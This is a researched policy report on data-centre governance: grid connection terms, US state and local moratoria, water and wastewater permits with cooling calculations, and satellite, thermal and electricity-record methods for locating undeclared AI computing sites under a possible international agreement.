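Ireland sets demanding conditions for connecting data centres to its grid. Under rules its energy regulator adopted in December 2025, a new data centre must provide enough on-demand generation or storage to match the capacity it requests. It must also meet at least 80% of its annual electricity use from new renewable projects in Ireland, though it has several years to reach that level. The regulator was concerned because Ireland's grid is small and data centres already used more than a fifth of its electricity.

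Singapore halted new data centres in 2019 and, after lifting the halt, began to allocate capacity by competition. A pilot round in 2023 awarded about 80 MW to four applicants. The next round offered at least 200 MW, and possibly more for projects that use new kinds of green energy. A government that already ranks applicants on energy efficiency could add safety to its criteria without a new procedure. But Singapore can be this selective because its land and power are scarce and many companies want to build there.

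The European Union requires only information. Data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand must report every year to a European database on their energy use, water use, waste heat and services to the grid. This threshold covers any large AI cluster, but the reports are about energy performance, and a regulator could not tell from them whether a data centre was running frontier training or a bank's payment system.

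The only precedent that dealt with AI risk was Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land to companies that would build frontier AI data centres at their own expense and bring new clean power to them. The companies also had to meet security standards, including for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and cooperate in evaluations of the national-security risks of models developed on the site. The government imposed these terms as a landlord and claimed no new power over the grid, so a company that disliked them could build on private land. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which aimed to speed up permits for data centres.

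### When governments refuse altogether

Refusing a connection is simpler than attaching terms to it, and in 2026 American governments began refusing connections on a large scale. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection. The same day, according to National Law Review, ERCOT suspended its first group study and stopped approving the energisation of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

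About 300 large data centres faced possible delays under Texas Governor Abbott's pause on approvals, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, said it had no authority to stop smaller ones. The pause also did not cover sites that build their own power plants or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

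Abbott closed some of the gaps on September 21, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data centres. An off-grid site may need such a permit for its power plant, or to take water from a river. In October two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still being issued, as Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants file on paper.

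Under the pause, developers had to disclose who owned each project, where its power would come from, how much electricity and water it would use and how it would cool its computers, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. By November 5, ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects. The individual answers remain confidential, and the reported questions did not cover AI models or computing customers. But the state obtained a detailed survey of its data-centre projects in about three months by withholding something developers needed, which is how supporters of safety conditions expect disclosure to work.

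Texas has since lifted the half of the freeze that covered permits from its environmental agency. Abbott lost re-election on November 3, and ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data-centre project. ERCOT's pause on grid approvals still appeared to be in force on November 28, with its audit reports due on December 10 and a commission meeting to discuss them on December 17. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules.

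New York acted before Texas. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium, which suspends environmental permits for new data centres of at least 50 MW, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*. The state's legislature had already passed a bill with a lower threshold of 20 MW. In April, Maine's legislature approved a freeze that also had a 20 MW threshold and would have lasted until November 2027, according to LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*, but the governor vetoed it.

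Cities and counties have moved faster than states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one local government moving to pause data centre construction. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and that Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

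In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The most common type was a cap on a site's electrical demand, typically 25 MW, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That is far too little for a frontier training campus. But state law often protects projects that already have their approvals.

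Data Center Watch, a research group, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026*). Its latest count, for the second quarter, is 45 projects worth $68 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026). Relae, another tracker, counts only cancellations. It found 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven cancellations a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. All these sums are planned costs, and some of the projects might never have gone ahead anyway.

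### What the two sides argue

Most opponents of data centres have local and practical reasons. *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), a call for a national halt by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, says that utilities spread the cost of new lines and power plants over all their customers. It says American household electricity prices rose 31% between 2020 and 2025, compared with 4% in the previous five years. The figure does not show how much of the rise is due to data centres, because much else happened in those years. The group also objects to data centres' noise and use of scarce water, the loss of farmland, and pollution from the gas and coal plants that supply them.

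The group also lists harms from AI itself, including lost jobs, deepfake videos and chatbots that harm children. It wants no new data centres until there are rules covering everything on its list. A safety researcher who worries about losing control of advanced AI might support the same moratorium, but could not count on it to last once electricity bills fell or developers agreed to pay for the power lines.

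Supporters of data centres point to tax revenue and construction work, and companies say that critics exaggerate their water use. Microsoft says its newer design uses about as much water as a restaurant. Another objection is that a blanket pause also stops projects that people want. Maine's governor vetoed the freeze because it made no exception for a project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A pause on new sites also does not change existing ones. It may even benefit their owners, because it protects them from competition and may let them charge higher rents.

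### Do moratoria slow frontier AI?

Cleanview has the best evidence of a slowdown. Developers began construction on 8.4 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity between July and September 2026, down 28% from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the previous quarter. The number of buildings fell from 96 to 65. But the third quarter was still 55% above the same quarter of 2025, and October was the second-biggest month on record, with 4.6 gigawatts. More than a third of that came from the three large buildings for Anthropic, for Oracle and OpenAI, and for Microsoft. A pause on new approvals does not stop every project. Microsoft's building is in Abilene, Texas, where construction began while both of the state's pauses were in force.

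Frontier developers may be the last to be affected by a moratorium, because they can pay more for a site and many of their projects already have approvals. The United States has 58 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction, compared with 65 gigawatts in operation, and most of the promised pauses would affect only projects that have not broken ground. A data centre that opens today results from a decision made about two years ago, so refusals in 2026 would mostly affect the computing available in 2028. They could matter by then, because nine states with 41% of the country's planned capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause.

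*Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, reports that lenders have started to look at local support before they finance a project. It also reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time. That forecast does not separate delays caused by local opposition from those caused by equipment shortages or the long wait for grid upgrades. Nobody has yet shown that a moratorium delayed the training of a frontier model.

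Some projects will move instead. The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* notes that while Singapore was refusing new data centres, developers built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where residents are now protesting too. A company can also stay where it is and do without the grid. Under the August pause in Texas, a developer who built a power plant on the site needed no approval from ERCOT. That developer would also have no grid connection agreement, and so would avoid any safety condition in one.

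## How much leverage do water and waste permits give?

A developer who builds a power plant on site can avoid the grid connection agreement, but the site may still need water, a sewer and a way to release its heat. In the United States, the water usually comes from a local utility. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, found that the large operators whose water sources they could identify took at least 93% of their water from municipal systems. A utility with little water to spare can refuse a new customer or require it to use a different cooling system.

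### Where the water goes

A cooling tower needs make-up water to replace what evaporates and what operators drain. The drained water, called blowdown, carries away minerals that would otherwise coat the pipes with scale.

Engineers measure the build-up in cycles of concentration. At four cycles, the water in the tower contains four times as much mineral as the incoming supply. For the concentration to stay steady, the blowdown has to carry away as much mineral as the make-up brings in, which gives a simple formula:

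*blowdown* = *evaporation* / (*cycles* − 1)

The site in the earlier example, which releases 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation, loses about 150 cubic metres of water an hour, or 3,600 a day. At four cycles of concentration it also discharges 1,200 cubic metres a day, so it needs 4,800 cubic metres of make-up water a day, nearly two Olympic swimming pools. Three-quarters of that water evaporates instead of reaching the sewer. Han and colleagues report about the same share for real data centres, compared with roughly 12% for the average customer of an American public water system.

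The calculation also gives 1.5 litres of evaporation per kilowatt-hour of heat. One large operator reported an average of 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2024 for its sites with evaporative cooling. The close match is partly a coincidence, because a real tower loses some heat without evaporation, which lowers water use, but also has to remove heat from the chillers, which raises it.

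Many sites use much less water. A large data centre in Iowa, which evaporates water mainly in hot weather, averaged only 0.19 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2022. Scaled to 100 MW of computers, it would take about 600 cubic metres from the utility on an average day. But Han and colleagues estimate from monthly billing records that it would need about 2,700 cubic metres on its busiest day.

A water utility's pipes and treatment plants have to cope with the day of highest demand. The peak supply requested for a planned AI site in Wisconsin was about 30 times the site's average use. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computers with evaporative cooling needs a reserved supply of 1,900 to 9,500 cubic metres a day, including a safety margin, and more in hot climates. In the latest federal survey, from 2006, American water systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people had an average of about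 3,200 cubic metres a day to spare. The researchers doubt that much has improved since then.

Some utilities have therefore had to turn projects away. When a developer asked for about 22,700 cubic metres a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". Money can solve part of the problem, though not always quickly. One technology company has pledged up to $400 million for water works in Louisiana. A one-gigawatt data centre in Lebanon, Indiana, may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when the utility expects to deliver the site's full allocation of 30,000 cubic metres a day. The operator describes the cooling as closed-loop, but the site will still evaporate water on the hottest days.

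### Replacing water with electricity

A designer can avoid most of this demand by using dry coolers or air-cooled chillers, but these work least well in the hottest weather. A dry cooler cannot cool its liquid below the temperature of the outside air, while an evaporative cooler can approach the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach through evaporation. On a desert afternoon at 40°C and 15% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21°C.

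A dry-cooled site uses more electricity because it has to run its fans harder or switch on chillers. According to company disclosures collected by Han and colleagues, evaporative coolers use 10% to 35% less electricity than equivalent air-cooled systems in peak summer conditions. The difference is smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, a data centre that relies mainly on dry cooling uses 6.4% to 10.2% more energy for the same amount of computing than an evaporative site owned by the same company. For a site drawing 100 MW in total, that would mean another 6 to 10 MW. Liquid-cooled chips narrow the gap because they tolerate warmer liquid, although about a fifth of the heat in their racks still goes into the air.

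A water restriction can add to the load on the grid during a heatwave, when the grid is least able to carry it. In Northern Virginia, where most data centres use dry cooling, Han and colleagues estimate that switching entirely to evaporative cooling would require 76,000 to 190,000 cubic metres of water a day from Loudoun Water. The utility had less than 114,000 available in 2022.

Before construction, a developer can usually choose a design that uses less water and request the little extra power it needs. Changing a finished site is much harder. Dry coolers take up more space than cooling towers, the pipes may need replacing, and the grid connection may not have capacity for the extra load. If the operator cannot find that power, it has to run fewer computers on hot days. A water authority therefore has the most leverage over the cooling design before construction starts.

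### Who controls each step

Several authorities may have a say, and a site with little evaporation can avoid some of them.

| What the site needs | Who usually decides | What they can require |
|---|---|---|
| Mains or reclaimed water | Local water utility | A cap on daily use, payment for new pipes, or a drier design |
| Water from a well or river | State or national water agency | A licence that limits the volume and purpose |
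| A sewer connection | Wastewater utility | Limits on volume, temperature, minerals and treatment chemicals |
| Discharge to a river | Environmental regulator | Treatment, temperature limits and monitoring |
| Coolants and refrigerants | Chemicals regulator | Safe handling, or a switch to another substance |
| Somewhere to send waste heat | Energy or planning authority | A study of heat reuse, or a connection to a heating network |

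Water utilities have the most leverage over sites that use evaporative cooling, but most of these utilities are small. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, compared with roughly 3,000 power utilities, and a town with a few thousand residents may be negotiating with one of the world's richest companies. An operator can bypass the utility by using wells, but then it has to deal with another regulator. In England, for instance, anyone who takes more than 20 cubic metres a day from a river or the ground generally needs a licence.

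Wastewater can be a separate constraint. The Indiana site's allocation includes 15,000 cubic metres a day of sewer capacity, so the utility has to expand its treatment works as well as its water supply. Blowdown is salty and may contain chemicals that prevent corrosion or kill bacteria. An operator can reduce its volume by recirculating the water for more cycles, but this makes the discharge more concentrated.

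Rules on coolants affect which equipment a developer buys more than whether a site can go ahead. The European Union is phasing down the fluorinated gases that many chillers use as refrigerants, so manufacturers have to redesign their products, but a developer can buy a chiller that uses a different refrigerant. Requirements to reuse waste heat affect where data centres are built, because pipes to a heating network are worth building only if customers are nearby. A 2023 European directive requires data centres above 1 MW to use their waste heat unless they can show that this is not technically or economically feasible. Most operators would presumably keep their own coolers for summer, when few buildings need heat, so closing the heating network would not stop the computers.

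### Tucson and Santiago

Project Blue, a data-centre campus outside Tucson, Arizona, lost its planned water supply but went ahead. Under the original plan, described on the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page, the city would have annexed the site and supplied treated wastewater for cooling. The developer, Beale, would have paid for more than $100 million of new water infrastructure. Two sites would have used an average of 1,910 acre-feet a year, or about 6,450 cubic metres a day. The city planned to cap their use and could have shut off the supply if Beale failed to replace the water it consumed.

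In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against any involvement in the project. Beale Infrastructure then announced a closed-loop, air-cooled design. Two county memos had named Amazon as the future operator, though Beale had never publicly confirmed its involvement. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon left because it could not accept air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta instead.

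State regulators still approved the campus's power agreement by four votes to one, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). In January 2026 the state water agency issued permits to pump 96.5 acre-feet a year from two wells, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. Beale expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, roughly 1% of the original figure, though that figure included a second site. Filling the cooling loop would take another one to three million gallons (3,800 to 11,400 cubic metres), but only once every several years.

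Water caused more trouble during construction. In spring 2026 the city discovered that a contractor was trucking in city water to control dust, and revoked its meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, and Beale paused work on the site while the contractor looked for another source. Cree (2026) reports in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that a local recycling business later stopped supplying the crews after a public backlash. Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that the wells were ready by December and that Beale said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028. The city had once given 2027 as the earliest opening date, though the parties were also arguing about issues other than water.

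Tucson's refusal changed the cooling system and apparently the operator, but it also removed the city's leverage over the site. Under the original plan, Tucson Water would have controlled the valves and meters. The campus now has its own wells. In KGUN9's *Well permits disclose how Project Blue will get its water*, Sharon Megdal, a water researcher at the University of Arizona, said a large utility would have been a better source because it could plan for the whole region.

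A dispute over water made Google start over on a data centre in Chile. The company obtained a permit in 2020 for the $200 million project in Cerrillos, part of Santiago. The data centre would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Semafor, in a country suffering from drought. According to Climate Case Chart, the municipality and 14 residents challenged the approval in court, although the municipality later withdrew. Google proposed air cooling while the dispute continued.

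In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit. The court told Google to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer under central Santiago, taking into account a possible change to the cooling system, according to Data Center Dynamics. That September, more than four years after the first permit, Google said it would start the process again, which meant preparing a new application (Reuters, *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one*, 2024).

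Another large test is under way in Arizona. Elon Musk is promoting a $50 billion AI campus near Willcox that faces questions about water and power ahead of a hearing on December 9, 2026 (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

### What water records reveal

New disclosure laws give officials another way to learn about planned sites, but water use is a poor measure of computing capacity. Among the 12 operators that Han and colleagues studied, water consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, a factor of more than 20. An official who knows only how much water a site uses could mistake a large site with dry cooling for a small one with evaporative cooling.

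Utah's law, in force since July 1, 2026, shows the problem. It applies to new data centres larger than 10,000 square feet whose operators plan to draw at least 75 acre-feet of water a year, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. Operators must report the location, expected water use and any discharge plans at least 90 days before construction. Once a site is running, the state normally publishes its full annual report, including its name. If the operator claims confidentiality, the state publishes only the amount of water withdrawn.

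Under the earlier assumptions of full evaporation and four cycles, 75 acre-feet a year would cool only about 5 MW. The threshold would therefore apply to small evaporative sites, while a much larger air-cooled campus could fall below it. Project Blue's expected use is less than a third of the threshold. Utah also exempts data centres that were operating or under construction before the law took effect.

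A New Jersey law passed in 2026 would give regulators much more information about a site's size. Twice a year, operators must report their total energy use, the energy used by computers and cooling, peak daily water use, water sources and backup power, according to News From The States. The law limits how much of this the public can see. California's governor vetoed a water-disclosure bill in 2025, and a later bill would have the state publish only anonymised totals, according to DLA Piper (2026).

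Peak use is more informative than an annual total, at least for planning the water supply. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) describes another California proposal, which would make developers estimate their use on the busiest day under penalty of perjury. Even a peak figure needs context, because developers often reserve more water than they expect to use. The water allocation of a campus in Leesburg, Virginia, was not enough to estimate its size, so Han and colleagues used its permits for diesel generators, which pointed to about 126 MW of computers.

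Water records can still reveal a project's existence, location and timetable early, but they may not identify its owner. A company called Bobcat Tucson Water LLC obtained Project Blue's well permits, and county officials had promised to keep Amazon's identity secret for up to five years. An AI safety authority would have to combine the water records with power contracts and building plans, and would need the right to ask who the computing customer was.

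### Using water against a running site

A utility can cut off a data centre's water, but reserve tanks give a site with evaporative cooling hours or days to respond, and an air-cooled site may be barely affected. A longer restriction could force an evaporative site to reduce its computing in hot weather. Thames Water, Britain's largest water utility, has reportedly discussed restricting data centres' peak use during the hottest periods. That would help protect households in a drought, but it would do little to control a dangerous AI system in winter.

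The legal grounds for acting are also narrow. Almost all of these rules exist to protect water supplies, rivers, public health or customers' bills, so a water authority would probably struggle to justify a condition about model testing. Proposals for reform have similar aims. Omaar and Pasricha (2026), in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, argue that regulators should consider the local harm a withdrawal causes, not just its volume. They want standard water accounting and incentives for drier cooling where water is scarce. Those incentives would make sense as water policy, but a water utility could no longer slow down any site that switched to dry cooling.

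## Can heat and electricity use reveal undeclared AI sites?

Permits, grid applications and water records describe sites that developers have disclosed. Officials might also need to find undeclared sites, for example if countries agreed to limit the training of very capable models and one of them secretly carried on. An undeclared site still needs a large power supply and has to release nearly all of that power outdoors as heat. The cooling equipment is obvious in satellite images of a campus that uses several hundred megawatts, but at a one-megawatt site it looks much like the equipment behind a hotel.

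### Measuring a site from above

Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating the size of a data centre from satellite images. Its analysts usually start with a lead, such as a news report, a permit or a social media post. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings there, and compared them with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. Size is weak evidence that a building is a data centre, because warehouses can be just as big. But an AI data centre usually has cooling equipment, rows of generators and a substation, while a warehouse usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

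The next step is to count fans. In images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, analysts can identify the type of cooling unit and see how many fans it has. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit are good predictors of how much heat it can remove. A simple formula then gives the IT load:

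*IT power* = *capacity per unit* × *number of units* / *cooling overhead*

The formula includes an overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so its capacity is somewhat larger than the IT load.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimated from this that the building has a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's usual conversion is that every three gallons a minute can remove about 4.4 kW of heat, which gives a capacity of about 212 MW.

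Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice its estimate or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, it had adjusted its model partly to fit the same reference data, so the errors may be larger at an unfamiliar site.

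The errors are larger if the analyst mistakes one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work at all for a few designs. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with an IT load of about a gigawatt, cools its computers directly with outside air and has no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI had to estimate its size from regulatory filings, chip efficiency and other people's reporting.

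Other evidence helps to narrow the range. An air-quality permit lists a site's backup generators and their capacity, which is often close to the site's peak demand, though this is increasingly untrue of the largest AI sites. The size of a substation gives a rougher estimate. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, could supply about 150 MW because it was about as large as another with that planned capacity. The utility's figures matched this estimate. Epoch AI had six separate estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

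Analysts can also tell roughly when a site starts running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia, China, through seven high-resolution images. In March 2026, one building had water vapour above its cooling towers, which suggested that its computers were on. A second had towers but no vapour, and a crane was still over it. By May, the second building had cars parked outside, and its fans had left coloured streaks in the image. (A satellite may record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in several places.) Epoch AI put the campus's capacity at 170 MW of IT load and about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August. It notes that data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

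All these sites were already known, at least approximately, before anyone measured them. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres and much better for checking developers' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman were complete. Images from earlier that month show that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel appeared nearly complete only in August. The federation also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they do not readily show how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use.

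### What a thermal camera adds

A thermal image can show which of the equipment visible in an ordinary photograph is hot. This mattered in Memphis, where xAI had installed gas turbines to power Colossus because the local utility could not supply enough electricity.

At the end of March 2025, campaigners flew over the site and photographed 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor then said xAI had told him that only 15 were operating, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. The centre, a legal group that opposed the turbines, arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed at least 33 turbines running, as Oil & Gas Watch reports. The centre put the total capacity of the 35 turbines at 421 MW and said xAI had no air permit for any of them.

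xAI later removed some of the turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. Thermal cameras have since caught the company again, this time in Southaven, Mississippi, where it built a gas plant for its second Memphis data centre. Drone footage from late January 2026 shows turbines running there without a permit, nearly two weeks after a federal ruling had reiterated that they needed one, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*.

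The Memphis flights disproved a specific claim within weeks and without access to the site. But they detected the site's gas turbines rather than its computers. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot, while cooling equipment releases heat at closer to air temperature. A site that took all its power from the grid would have no turbines to count. The campaigners also knew where to fly and could do so legally. A thermal image shows that a turbine is running but not, by itself, how much power it produces.

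Satellites can also take thermal images, although with less detail. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu says the image reveals activity in the cooling systems and substations, but the company sells such images, and it was again looking at a site it already knew about.

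Finding an unknown site this way would be harder because the background is also warm. Strong midday sun delivers about one kilowatt per square metre, so a 10 MW data centre releases about as much heat as one hectare of ground receives from the sun. The ground cools at night, however, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a data centre that runs constantly may stay within a narrow temperature range day and night. This difference may help to distinguish the two. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites because the heat is difficult to mask. Both papers survey possible methods but do not test them on hidden data centres.

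### How small a site can analysts find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to work out how small an AI site must be to escape detection. They write for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and have in mind an international agreement limiting AI development. Enforcing it would require stopping known sites from breaking the rules, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as sites get smaller, because the other two tasks concern chips that inspectors already know about.

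They compare sites of three sizes, using a round figure of 1 kW per chip:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | What it resembles | Detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Unusual for a building of its size | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket | Much harder |
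| 100 | 100 kW | A few small outdoor units | Any business with packaged air conditioning | Fails |

The largest of these sites stands out because buildings of its size rarely have cooling towers. The towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have them, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. But 10,000 H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, so an analyst would see a row of tall towers beside a fairly small building.

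Suppliers' standard designs for 1 MW data centres use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad, and many ordinary buildings have them too. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioners that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The 10 MW limit may be optimistic for newer designs. Small sites rarely have cooling towers, but some large sites lack them too. If its chips accept warm liquid, a 10 MW site can use dry coolers instead. An analyst might still notice that the building has unusually many fans for its size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that each air-cooled chiller is rated at a few hundred tons of cooling. If each provides 300 tons, or about 1 MW, a 10 MW site would need about ten. That is a lot for a building of 2,000 square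 metres, but it is less distinctive than a row of towers, and factories and cold stores also have large cooling plants.

The main experimental evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, since a program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's performance could start to fall anywhere in that range. The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a program that labelled every building a data centre would score perfectly.

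Koopmanschap and Barten also consider how much of the world's AI hardware researchers have already located. At the time of their analysis, Epoch AI had identified sites that held 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips it knew of. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one counts chips and the other measures computing capacity, but the early figure was low mostly because Epoch AI had looked for few sites. Epoch AI still concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it says that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

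Sales and company records account for more chips than satellite images do. They connect 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, though ownership does not reveal where a chip is. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a site with a million H100s would need well over a gigawatt and would be very hard to miss. The same number of chips would be much harder to find if they were spread across a thousand sites of 1,000 chips each.

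Some proposed agreements would require inspectors to find much smaller sites than this. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Another would prohibit computing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second and require a licence above 10¹⁷. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision often used for training, so those limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100 chips. Satellite images might help enforce the prohibition but would be almost useless for enforcing the licence requirement.

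By a rough calculation, a single site small enough to escape notice would be too slow to match recent frontier models unless training methods become much more efficient, though it could reproduce the capabilities of older ones. According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful AI systems as of 2024 had taken about 10²⁵ operations to train. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and complete such a run in about 290 days. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. The same site would need about 40 years for that, and a site with 10,000 H100s would need about four.

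Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge several weaknesses in their paper. Their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single piece of open research, which shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The paper leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. It also doesn't examine legal obstacles, commercial obstacles or sovereignty disputes, any of which might stop a search before technical limits do, and it has little evidence about deliberately hidden sites.

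### Searching electricity records

A utility knows how much electricity each of its customers uses, so a government could ask it to look for customers whose consumption resembles that of a data centre. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a data centre draws a large and fairly constant amount around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores, chemical plants and paper mills. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW.

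This causes a base-rate problem, which arises in any search for something very rare. Even an accurate test produces mostly false leads, because there are so many innocent customers for it to be wrong about:

*false leads* = *false-alarm rate* × *number of innocent customers*

Suppose a country has a million commercial customers and its screening program wrongly flags 1% of them, producing 10,000 false leads. If the country also has ten hidden AI sites and the program finds nine of them, only about one in 1,100 flagged customers is a real case. Inspectors visiting ten addresses a day would need almost three years to check them all.

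Screening works better for large loads because fewer customers have them. If 2,000 customers in the same country use more than 10 MW, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 20 false leads, which inspectors could check in a few days. Screening therefore becomes less useful at about the same size as satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. Many ordinary businesses also use 100 kW.

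Combining electricity records with satellite images would shorten the list. If an analysis of the images also had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its mistakes were independent of the electricity screening's, the 10,000 false leads would fall to 100. The two methods are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as independent. A refrigerated warehouse has a constant load and a lot of cooling equipment, so both methods could easily flag it by mistake. Inspectors would also need other information, such as who owns the building and what the company sells.

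Wasil and colleagues propose using energy data to monitor data centres as well as to find them. If inspectors could measure how much electricity reaches a data centre, they could estimate how much computing it does and whether it exceeds an agreed limit. Inspectors could get the data from a country's grid records, which might require espionage, or from their own measuring devices. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use to check whether officials had exaggerated it.

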